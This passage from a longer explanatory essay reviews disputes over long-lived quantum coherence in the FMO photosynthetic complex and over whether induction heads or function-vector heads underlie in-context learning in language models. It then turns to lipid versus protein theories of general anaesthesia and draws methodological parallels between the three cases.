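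The review's 18 authors include the leaders of the room-temperature and polarisation experiments and nobody from Engel's, Fleming's or Scholes's current groups, so it is not an independent judgement. However, one author, Tomáš Mančal, was also an author of the 2007 paper and later helped develop the vibronic model. The tests using mutants, the polarisation filter and the isolated pigment have different weaknesses, and all of them point to vibration as the source of the long-lived beats, so the case doesn't depend on the review's authority.

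Engel's group still argued that the protein protects coherence. In *Correlated Protein Environments*, Rolczynski, Zheng and colleagues (2018) reported that the excitons in FMO shift in energy almost identically after a laser pulse, and that these synchronised shifts prolong coherence. Cao and colleagues replied by pointing to the simulations, which show no relevant correlations. They added that correlations strong enough to protect the beats would also slow the downhill flow of energy, because the fluctuations that destroy the beats also let the excitons shed surplus energy.

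The evidence that electronic coherence was short-lived was weaker than the evidence about the source of the long beats. Each estimate of the lifetime required researchers to subtract vibrations, choose frequencies for a fit or infer one kind of coherence from another. *Full microscopic simulations uncover persistent quantum effects in primary photosynthesis* (2025) has since challenged the short lifetime. Thyrhaug and colleagues had detected mixing between excitons and vibrations but could not say how it affects energy transfer. Whether any form of coherence helps the bacterium was a separate question, and it was unclear whether sunlight, which does not arrive in timed pulses, creates these superpositions at all.

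## Photosynthesis: the renewed dispute and the question of function

In October 2025 Nicola Lorenzoni and colleagues at Ulm University reopened the dispute over FMO with *Full microscopic simulations uncover persistent quantum effects in primary photosynthesis*. They conclude that coherence between excitons lasts about a picosecond even at room temperature, roughly as long as energy takes to cross the protein. They also argue that three of the tests used against long-lived coherence cannot rule it out. Coauthors Susana Huelga and Martin Plenio had worked with Chin and colleagues on the earlier paper in which vibrations revive electronic coherence, so the new conclusion fits a view they already held.

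### A simulation with the full vibrational spectrum

Simulating FMO requires knowing which vibrations act on each pigment and how strongly. Earlier simulations made one of two simplifications. Some treated the effect of vibrations on the excitons as a small correction, a doubtful assumption because this effect is about as strong as the coupling between pigments. Others calculated the effect in full but merged dozens of sharp vibrational frequencies into a few broad bands, because the computation required grows steeply with detail.

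Lorenzoni and colleagues avoided both simplifications. They used the measured spectrum, which combines 62 vibrations inside each pigment, from 46 to 1,545 cm⁻¹, with a smooth background from the protein. To make the calculation feasible, they replaced the vibrations with about thirty damped oscillators that affect the excitons in the same way for the first picosecond. On a two-pigment problem, their results closely matched those of an independent method.

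They started with all seven excitons in a superposition with similar weights, as a laser pulse might produce, and followed the coherence between each pair:

- At 77 K, the coherence between the two lowest excitons oscillated for about a picosecond. The largest oscillation had a frequency close to the energy gap between the excitons, with smaller and faster oscillations on top.
- At 300 K, the large oscillations at the gap frequency faded within 300 fs. The small, fast ones continued to the end of the simulation at 1 ps, at frequencies typical of vibrations inside the pigments.

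The group then substituted the blurred spectrum that Duan and colleagues had used to interpret their 2017 room-temperature experiment, and all the oscillations at 300 K disappeared. The total coupling to vibrations is nearly the same in both spectra, 232 and 224 cm⁻¹, so the difference comes from how the coupling is distributed over frequencies. The new result therefore does not depend on unrealistically weak coupling, unlike some of the early models.

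The small oscillations arise because a higher exciton can pass to a lower one by setting off a vibration. During this transfer, the system is in a superposition of "higher exciton, no vibration" and "lower exciton, one vibration", which creates a phase relation between the two excitons. Vibrations with energies far from the exciton gap also take part, because the coupling to a vibration is about a tenth of its frequency and so grows along with the mismatch. For a gap of 200 cm⁻¹, a vibration at 1,000 cm⁻¹ has a mismatch of 800 cm⁻¹ and a coupling of about 100 cm⁻¹, while one at 1,500 cm⁻¹ has a mismatch of 1,300 cm⁻¹ and a coupling of about 150 cm⁻¹. The ratio of coupling to mismatch is nearly the same for both.

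The picosecond lifetime is partly an input to the model, because the group assumed that each vibration inside a pigment dies out with a time constant of 1 ps. The simulation is therefore not independent evidence of how long the vibrations last. The assumption is reasonable, though, and perhaps even cautious, since Thyrhaug and colleagues measured vibrational beats with a decay time of about 2 ps at 77 K.

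### Line width, correlation signs and mutants

Duan and colleagues had inferred a short coherence lifetime from the width of a peak in the two-dimensional spectrum. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested this inference by simulating the spectrum of two coupled pigments at 77 K, using FMO's vibrational spectrum. The peak width corresponded to a lifetime of about 200 fs, but the excited-state part of the signal oscillated for up to 1 ps. In this model, then, coherence between excitons can last longer than the lifetime inferred from the peak width.

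Duan and colleagues had also compared the oscillations at pairs of points that mirror each other across the diagonal of the spectrum. Approximate theory suggested that excited-state coherence would make the two points rise and fall together, giving a positive correlation, so they took negative correlations as a sign of vibrations in the ground state. An experiment records only the sum of the excited-state and ground-state contributions, but a simulation can calculate each separately. In the two-pigment model, the sum resembled the pattern measured in FMO, and each contribution had regions of both positive and negative correlation, so a negative correlation doesn't show which state produced the oscillations.

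Both objections rely on a two-pigment model at 77 K, while the disputed experiment used the whole protein at 296 K. One counterexample can show that an inference is not generally valid, but not that the inference gave the wrong answer for FMO at room temperature.

Maiuri and colleagues studied mutants with altered exciton energies and found that the beat frequencies hardly changed. *Living on the edge*, a study of light harvesting in green sulphur bacteria, took this as clear evidence that the oscillations have nothing to do with excited electronic states or energy transfer. Lorenzoni and colleagues simulated the full complex at 77 K with four randomly varied sets of pigment energies. The large oscillations changed frequency, but the small, fast ones stayed nearly the same. A nearly unchanged frequency is therefore compatible with coherence between excitons, provided that vibrations set the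 frequency.

This weakens the strongest reading of the mutant study but does little to support the 2007 interpretation, in which the beat frequency was the energy gap between two excitons. In both the new simulation and the old theory, such a beat should still shift when the gap changes.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

None of the groups whose tests were criticized seems to have published a direct reply. The closest is *Quantum coherent dynamics in photosynthetic protein complexes* (2025), a review by Duan, Dwayne Miller and others. Its abstract still describes coherence as fragile under physiological conditions and attributes the direction of energy flow to the interaction between pigments and protein. The review appeared less than three months after the simulation, so it is weak evidence of how the group judges the new work.

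At room temperature, the two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. The 2020 review held that electronic beats typically fade in less than 100 fs, and in the new simulation they fade within 300 fs. A beat with a decay constant of 100 fs has only 5% of its amplitude left after 300 fs, so both descriptions could fit nearly the same curve.

Whether the small oscillations that remain count as "quantum coherence" is largely a matter of definition. Lorenzoni and colleagues count any phase relation between excitons, or between mixtures of excitons and vibrations, as a quantum effect if it lasts about as long as energy transfer. Someone who accepts all their numbers might still call the same oscillation vibrational, because a vibration drives it and sets its frequency.

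The simulation and the experiment do disagree at 77 K. The simulated beat between the two lowest excitons lasts about a picosecond, whereas Thyrhaug and colleagues saw the electronic beat vanish within 240 fs. Averaging may explain some of the difference. The simulated curve uses one set of pigment energies, but a real sample contains many proteins with slightly different energies, so their beats drift out of step. Lorenzoni and colleagues warn that measurements on many molecules may underestimate coherence in a single one. But they simulated spectra only for the two-pigment model, so it is unclear whether averaging accounts for the whole difference.

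Another group has since proposed that the measurement itself helps produce the beats. Chen and Davidović (2026), in *Correlation-Enabled Beatings in Two-Dimensional Electronic Spectroscopy*, simulated two FMO pigments whose surroundings retain a memory of earlier events. Each laser pulse acts on existing correlations between the pigments and their surroundings, and this can restore coherence after the pulse. In the model, beats lasted for picoseconds, but they largely disappeared when the surroundings had a shorter memory or when the simulation erased the correlations at each pulse.

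If this explanation is right, a long-lived beat could be a product of the pulse sequence and provide little evidence about an undisturbed protein. But the explanation does not fit the mutant data well. The simulated beat had a frequency near 200 cm⁻¹, which is the gap between the two excitons, so it should have shifted in the mutants. The model also assumes weak coupling to the surroundings, which the Ulm group disputes for FMO.

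### Whether coherence could help the bacterium

Lund University argued in a statement about the 2020 review that coherence disappears far too quickly to play a role in photosynthesis. The new simulation weakens this argument, but a longer lifetime does not establish a function, because coherence could last for a picosecond without changing how much energy arrives.

One reason for doubt is that crossing FMO is only one step in the journey from the antenna to the reaction centre. Suppose that this step takes 1 ps, delivery to the reaction centre takes another 30 ps, and a waiting excitation is lost after 1,000 ps on average. (These values are illustrative.) About 3% of excitations are then lost, nearly all of them during the slow step. If coherence halved the time needed to cross FMO, it would save only

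0.5 / 1,000 = 0.05%,

or one excitation in 2,000. A quantum speed-up could be real and still hardly matter to the organism. This argument does not apply if coherence also speeds up the slow step, or if it serves another purpose, such as protecting the protein from excess light.

Another objection is that sunlight, unlike a laser pulse, does not excite many proteins at the same moment and with a definite phase. FMO also receives its energy mainly from the antenna, so even a bright flash of sunlight would not normally produce the superposition that Lorenzoni and colleagues used as their starting state.

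This rules out a direct comparison between the laser experiments and photosynthesis in sunlight, but it does not rule out every form of coherence. In the mechanism that Lorenzoni and colleagues describe, a single exciton can develop coherence with another through its vibrations. In their simulation at 77 K, which started with only the highest exciton, removing the vibrations above 700 cm⁻¹, or blurring them while keeping the total coupling the same, noticeably changed the flow of energy into the lowest exciton. The vibrations therefore affect transport in the model, but this result does not isolate the effect of coherence, because vibrations also take up surplus energy in ordinary hopping.

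### Removing coherence and keeping the rest

Comparing models with more and less coherence will not answer the question either. Liu and Du (2026), in *Time-resolved role of coherence and delocalization in photosynthetic energy transfer*, varied the electronic structure of a simplified pathway through FMO. More energy reached the reaction centre when early coherence was high, and less when much coherence remained late. They concluded that late coherence should be suppressed to improve trapping. But an excitation still spread over the pigments has not yet reached the reaction centre, so late coherence may be partly a result of slow trapping. The changes in electronic structure could also have affected both late coherence and trapping.

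Liebert and Scholes (2026), in *Operational Impact of Quantum Resources in Chemical Dynamics*, address this problem with a paired comparison. Physicists describe the state of an excitation with a table of numbers, the density matrix ρ. In the version used here, the diagonal entries give the probability of finding the excitation on each pigment, and the off-diagonal entries describe the coherence between pigments. Let G(ρ) be the same table with the off-diagonal entries set to zero. Both states then evolve under the same dynamics, Λ, and one compares a chosen readout M, such as the probability that energy has reached the reaction centre. The measure is the largest difference for any starting state:

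C = max over ρ of | M(Λ(ρ)) − M(Λ(G(ρ))) |.

A pair of pigments with equal energies and no surroundings shows how this works. Let J be the coupling between a donor and an acceptor, and let M be the probability of finding the excitation on the acceptor. The excitation starts equally shared between them. Without initial coherence, the probability stays at ½, because the flows in the two directions cancel. With full coherence, it is

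½ + ½ sin(φ) sin(2Jt/ħ),

where φ is the phase of the donor part relative to the acceptor part. The largest possible difference is therefore

C = ½ |sin(2Jt/ħ)|.

For J = 100 cm⁻¹, C first reaches its maximum of ½ after 42 fs. The excitation is then certain to be on the acceptor if φ is 90° and on the donor if φ is −90°. If φ is zero, the initial coherence has no effect at any time. The amount of coherence is the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from its presence alone whether it helps, hinders or does nothing.

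The equivalent experiment in a neural network would be an ablation with a matched baseline. The experiment would remove one feature, leave the populations and dynamics unchanged, and measure a chosen output.

In *Operational bounds and diagnostics for coherence in energy transfer* (2026), the same two researchers add surroundings at 300 K. The influence of initial coherence on the acceptor then fades faster when the surroundings are more strongly coupled or have a longer memory. They also study chains of up to 50 pigments that end in a trap. If C is 0.1 for the trapped energy, initial coherence can change the yield by at most 10 percentage points. If C is close to zero, initial coherence cannot matter for that readout, however the light prepares it.

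A large C is harder to interpret, because the starting state that produces it may never occur in nature. The measure as applied here also removes coherence between pigments, whereas the dispute over FMO concerns coherence between excitons. A single exciton spread over two pigments has coherence between pigments but not between excitons. C also leaves out any coherence that forms after the start, which is the kind most likely to matter in sunlight.

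Gestsson and Olaya-Castro (2026), in *Characterizing the functional role of quantum coherence in energy transfer*, study that later coherence. They start with no coherence between excitons and split the rate of energy transfer into a part that would remain without it and a part that depends on it. If k is the full rate and k₀ the rate without the contribution of coherence, then

f = 1 − k₀/k.

A positive f means that coherence speeds up transfer, and a negative one that it slows it down.

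In a model of two bacteriochlorophylls at 300 K, coherence slowed transfer when the exciton gap was below roughly 208 cm⁻¹, the thermal energy at that temperature, and modestly sped it up when the gap was larger. Several gaps in FMO are close to this value, so the model does not clearly predict whether coherence speeds or slows transfer there. When Gestsson and Olaya-Castro fixed the difference in pigment energies at 400 cm⁻¹ and varied the coupling to the surroundings, transfer was fastest where coherence was slowing it down, so efficient transfer is poor evidence that coherence is helping.

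They question how experiments could validate approaches like Liebert and Scholes's, and suggest that ultrafast spectroscopy could test their own approach. But spectroscopy can measure only the full rate k. Researchers would still have to calculate k₀, so any test would depend on the model describing the surroundings correctly.

### What has failed and what remains open

Part of the 2007 claim has failed. At the temperatures where the bacteria live, the long-lived beats do not show energy moving through FMO in a lasting superposition of excitons, which beats at a frequency set by their energy gap. Even in the Ulm simulation, the strongest recent case for coherence, the beats from such a superposition fade within 300 fs at 300 K.

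Researchers do not yet know whether mixing with vibrations lets a weaker coherence between excitons last for a picosecond at room temperature. The simulation is good evidence that this is possible, but no experiment has yet cleanly separated such coherence from vibrations in the ground state. The larger claim, that coherence makes photosynthesis more efficient and that evolution selected for it, has no direct experimental support. Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, also consider the functional role of coherence unresolved.

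The most immediate test would be to simulate the spectra of all seven pigments, with realistic variation between proteins, and compare them with existing data from normal and mutant FMO. Lorenzoni and colleagues also propose two new experiments. In their two-pigment model, ground-state vibrations produce almost no oscillations above about 1,600 cm⁻¹, while excited states do, so experimenters could look for beats in that range. They could also excite the fast vibrations with an infrared pulse and check whether energy transfer changes. If only vibrations close to the exciton gaps matter, the pulse should have little effect.

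Gassab and colleagues suggest testing function by changing particular exciton-vibration resonances, or how fast coherence fades, while keeping the pigments' arrangement and energies as constant as possible. Researchers would then measure energy transport under near-natural conditions as well as the oscillations. If the oscillations changed but transport did not, that would count strongly against a functional role for the coherence behind them. Gassab and colleagues acknowledge that the test is very demanding, because experimenters still struggle to distinguish coherence that appears only in the spectra from the transport-relevant spreading of excitations over several pigments.

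## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never states that the task is to find opposites. The model does this without any change to its weights. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and they call a prompt with a few worked examples a few-shot prompt. In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that one simple kind of attention head, the induction head, is responsible for most in-context learning. In 2025 two researchers at Berkeley repeated earlier experiments that removed induction heads, but left a second kind of head intact. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did little more harm than removing heads at random.

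### How an induction head copies

Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Brandt" and later the word "Ada" again, and that each name is one token. Two attention heads in different layers then work together to predict "Brandt":

1. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Brandt" now carries the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches the key of any position that follows an "Ada". Here that is the position of "Brandt".
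3. The induction head copies "Brandt" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. At each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly a head attends to the token that came next in the first copy, then average these values to get the head's induction score.

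Literal copying cannot solve the prompt about opposites, because the tokens that follow the earlier arrows are "cold" and "small", and both are wrong answers. If induction heads drive few-shot learning, they must also do something looser, such as matching words that are similar but not identical.

### What the 2022 evidence supported

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers during training. Their main measure was not the accuracy of few-shot answers but how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

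D = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀.

L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

Early in training, D rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed neither change. The team then altered the architecture so that a token's key could include information about the token before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, D rose in one-layer models too, and rose earlier than before in deeper ones.

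Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of D seemed to come from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and relied mainly on the timing and on individual examples, such as a head that copied random tokens and also matched words across English, French and German.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this gap, grading the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "Strong, Causal" for small models without MLPs and "Medium, Correlational" for large models. They also named a possible confounder. The abrupt change might occur when a model first learns to combine layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

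### Function vector heads

A rival candidate appeared the following year. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads whose outputs carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Researchers find these function vector (FV) heads by activation patching:

1. They run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as opposites, and average a head's output at the last token.
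2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They run the shuffled prompt again, with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.

The head's FV score is the resulting change in the probability p of the correct answer, averaged over many prompts and tasks:

FV score = p(shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(shuffled prompt).

The sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs is a function vector for the task. If researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a shuffled prompt, the model often performs the task anyway.

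From the start, the two kinds of head were hard to tell apart. On few-shot prompts, the heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might. Some, but not all, of these heads also showed the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and an FV score, and took the top 2% on each. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for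 FV score.

This correlation can distort the results of an ablation even when the top sets do not overlap. In a model with 1,024 heads, an FV head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 82nd on the induction list. Ablating the top 2% of that list (20 heads) leaves it in place, but ablating the top 10% (102 heads) removes it. Any resulting damage then looks like evidence for induction, even if losing the FV head caused it.

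Yin and Steinhardt's remedy was ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for FV score and took the next-ranked induction head instead. When they removed FV heads, they skipped the top induction heads in the same way. They ablated 1% to 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads.

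Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing FV heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still caused large losses, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect.

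The comparison favours FV heads in one respect, because the FV score selects heads for their effect on few-shot answers, which is very close to what the final test measures, while the induction score measures only attention on random text. Testing on new tasks does not remove this advantage. But the advantage cannot explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones, which is the strongest evidence against the 2022 hypothesis.

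Other ablations seem to contradict it. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One task was to label four-letter sequences by whether they repeated a pair of letters. With ten examples, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy only to 85.9%.

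Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude FV heads, but that may not be the whole explanation. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 1% of its induction heads should contain few FV heads. The task probably matters too. Its only possible answers were the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar", which both appeared in the prompt, so a head that copies could help directly.

In a second experiment, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads. They took this as evidence for the induction mechanism itself. But in a few-shot prompt, the blocked tokens include the answers in the examples, which FV heads also attend to, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two mechanisms.

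### Two measures with one name

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues had defined in-context learning as the loss difference D and distinguished it from few-shot accuracy, but later researchers often called both "in-context learning". When Yin and Steinhardt measured D in models above 345 million parameters, the result reversed, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads. The gap between the two effects shrank as models grew.

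Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* why D favours induction. Ordinary text is repetitive, so there is more to copy at position 500 than at position 50. In the team's training data, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same stretch of text, so an induction head could have predicted them. When the team calculated D only at positions where copying could not give the right token, its sudden rise during training disappeared.

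Another team has since repeated the ablation with exclusion on models of a 3-billion-parameter design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model with two variants, one whose layers were duplicated during training and one that runs a block of layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads harmed few-shot answers more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse held for D. The damage from removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, as expected if they copy from earlier text, because later positions have more of it to copy from.

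The replication supports the revision but also limits it. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of induction heads while sparing the top FV heads, few-shot performance fell further in the two variants than in the ordinary model. How much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning therefore depends partly on how a model acquires its depth.

### Induction heads as precursors

Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while FV heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at around step 1,000, so FV heads cannot easily explain its first rise. Many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, but no head changed from an FV head into an induction head.

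Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They call for an experiment that suppresses induction during training.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text, but excluded repeated pairs from the loss in one of them, so that training gave it little reward for copying. That model had only one head out of 128 with an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. As a control, the team trained a third model for 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens from the loss. At that point, it copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with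 suppressed copying.

Across 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, the model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the team prevented this, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the model with suppressed copying scored 22.1%. FV heads still formed, and few-shot ability developed at about the same time in both models.

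These results make it unlikely that few-shot learning needs the abrupt formation of many strong induction heads. It may still need some induction, because weaker forms of the attention pattern survived. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses only one training run per condition, although trends were similar in two further runs and in a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse, encouraging induction. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with equal amounts of computation, mixing short snippets into some models' training text. A typical snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The snippets made little difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best without them.

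Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism does not make a model depend on it. Their smaller models support this, since induction heads appeared in earlier layers without a consistent gain in accuracy. The largest model offers less support, because training it on ordinary text produced clear induction heads in earlier layers than training it on any of the mixtures, and also gave the best score on the simple tasks, as one would expect if induction helped.

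Sabry and Belz's ablations point to the same conclusion. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, removing the top induction heads in each layer reduced the score on the simple tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads reduced it by 4.0%. But they did not exclude FV heads from removal, so the result has the same confounder as the earlier ablations.

### Limits of the newer explanation

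*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Without them, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Removing the meaning-copying heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. The standard induction score uses random tokens, so it mainly finds token-copying heads, and a small effect for those heads does not rule out a broader role for copying.

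Models also have at least one mechanism besides induction heads and FV heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which the answer to every sum is one too high. In Llama 2, the heads that carry this rule are in layers 29 to 31, whereas the known FV heads all come before layer 20.

Function vectors may also be less general than their name suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found that the two vectors were nearly at right angles. In one example, the vector for opposites should have turned "salty" into "sweet", but the version from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Patching still identified the same heads across formats. The heads therefore affect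 the answer, but their output combines information about the task with information about the prompt's format.

Even heads that respond to the same examples can have opposite effects on the model's answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected candidate FV heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the examples' labels, and found that some supported the correct answer while others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on two artificial rule-following tasks. In one model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both left them almost unchanged.

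A group of heads can therefore matter a great deal even if removing the whole group has no visible effect. Yin and Steinhardt also removed heads as a group, which weakens their evidence that the remaining induction heads contribute nothing special. Their finding that FV heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy is still well supported.

### The parallel with photosynthesis

Heads that score high for induction also tend to score high for function vectors, so a drop in accuracy after an ablation could come from disrupting either mechanism. The beats in FMO were similarly ambiguous, since they could come from vibrations or from pairs of excitons. Researchers made progress in both cases by changing one candidate while largely preserving the other, using mutant proteins in FMO and ablation with exclusion in language models.

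This strategy cannot resolve mixtures such as the vibronic states in FMO and the attention heads that score high on both measures. Excluding those heads leaves them untested, so researchers still do not know which of their two functions contributes to few-shot answers.

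## General anaesthesia and solubility in fat

General anaesthetics are drugs that reversibly remove consciousness and, at sufficient doses, stop patients from moving in response to surgery. They include xenon, diethyl ether and chloroform, which have little in common chemically. Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently found that an anaesthetic's potency closely follows its solubility in oil. For most of the twentieth century, researchers took this as evidence that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, two researchers in London found the same relationship in a purified protein with no fat present.

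### The Meyer-Overton correlation

Meyer measured how much of each drug it took to anaesthetise tadpoles, and compared this with how the drug divided itself between olive oil and water. For inhaled anaesthetics, researchers now use two similar numbers. The oil/gas partition coefficient, λ, is the drug's concentration in oil divided by its concentration in the gas above the oil, once the two have reached equilibrium. The minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) is the concentration in the lungs that stops half of subjects from moving in response to a painful stimulus, so a potent drug has a low MAC. The Meyer-Overton correlation then takes the form

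MAC × λ ≈ constant.

| Agent | λ | MAC (atmospheres) | MAC × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Cyclopropane | 11.5 | 0.092 | 1.06 |
| Isoflurane | 97 | 0.0115 | 1.12 |
| Halothane | 220 | 0.0075 | 1.65 |

The values for isoflurane are standard ones, and the others come from *pharmacology inhalant anesthetics*. Halothane is 157 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide and 140 times as potent, so the product hardly changes. (Nitrous oxide has a MAC above one atmosphere, which means that it can reach this endpoint alone only in a pressure chamber.)

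The product indicates how much of the drug would be in the oil at the anaesthetic dose. The four values correspond to about 40 to 65 millimoles per litre at body temperature. In *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025) give about 30 millimoles per litre for real lipid membranes, or roughly 3% of the molecules in the membrane. They note that the correlation holds across four orders of magnitude of drug potency.

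According to the lipid theory, anaesthesia begins when enough drug molecules have dissolved in a nerve cell's membrane. This membrane is a double layer of fatty molecules, and it holds the ion channels that produce electrical signals. If the theory is right, the shape of the drug molecules should hardly matter, and half doses of two drugs should add up to one full dose, as they usually do. In different versions of the theory, the drugs made the membrane swell or become more fluid, which disturbed the channels. High pressure can reverse anaesthesia in tadpoles, which fitted the idea of a swollen membrane, although pressure might equally squeeze a drug out of a pocket in a protein.

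The correlation also had exceptions. *The anesthetic potencies of alkanethiols for rats* gives the usual product as 1.82 ± 0.56 atmospheres, but only 0.156 ± 0.072 for the simple alcohols from methanol to octanol. These alcohols therefore work at about a tenth of the expected concentration in oil. A tenfold error is easy to overlook on a graph covering several orders of magnitude.

### The same correlation in a protein without lipid

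Fireflies produce light with luciferase, an enzyme that acts on a smaller molecule called luciferin. Luciferase dissolves in water and works without a membrane, and its activity is easy to measure from the light. For *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?*, Franks and Lieb (1984) added anaesthetics to the pure enzyme and measured the concentration of each that halved its activity. The drugs included inhaled agents such as halothane and chloroform, as well as alcohols, ketones, ethers and alkanes. Over a 100,000-fold range of potencies, these concentrations were essentially the same as those that anaesthetise animals.

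Franks and Lieb also found that the drugs compete with luciferin for a place on the enzyme. The site had room for one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one. For a drug that binds one molecule at a time, the standard equation for competitive inhibition gives the concentration that halves the activity as

I₅₀ = K_I (1 + S / K_M).

Here S is the concentration of luciferin, K_M is the luciferin concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its maximum speed, and K_I is lower for drugs that bind more tightly. Adding more luciferin raises I₅₀ by the same factor for every such drug, so it does not change their ranking or relative potencies. The evidence against the lipid theory depends only on these, though the close match to the doses for animals depends partly on the amount of luciferin.

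Luciferase served as a null model for the lipid theory, much as networks with random weights do for sparse autoencoders. The proposed cause, a drug dissolving in a membrane, was absent, but the same correlation appeared. The correlation therefore no longer counted as evidence for membranes over proteins. Researchers should ideally test a null model before they build a theory on a signal, but here the control came more than eighty years after the correlation was found.

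The experiment did not refute the lipid theory, since a membrane could still be the real site of action. Ueda and Matsuki (2000) point out in *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule* that the correlation shows only that the site physically resembles olive oil, as both lipids and proteins can.

The luciferase result did not identify the protein that anaesthetics act on in humans. The review *Touch, light, wounding* notes that luciferase plays no part in human consciousness, and Franks and Lieb reported that most proteins are insensitive to anaesthetics at the relevant concentrations. They nevertheless suggested an "obvious mechanism": anaesthetics compete with the body's own molecules for specific receptors.

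That suggestion went beyond the evidence. Franks and Lieb (1994) revised their view in *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia*, concluding that anaesthetics act directly on proteins, but that the effect that best fits anaesthesia is that they strengthen inhibitory ion channels. Strengthening a receptor's response to its natural partner is different from simply taking that partner's place, as anaesthetics do with luciferin.

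### Tests that separated the two theories

To distinguish the theories, researchers needed cases in which solubility in fat and fit to a protein predict different results. Many drugs exist in two mirror-image forms, which make such a test possible. Both forms dissolve equally well in olive oil, but a protein pocket is asymmetric and may hold one more tightly. In 1998 Franks, Lieb and co-workers found that one form of etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, was more than ten times as potent in tadpoles as the other.

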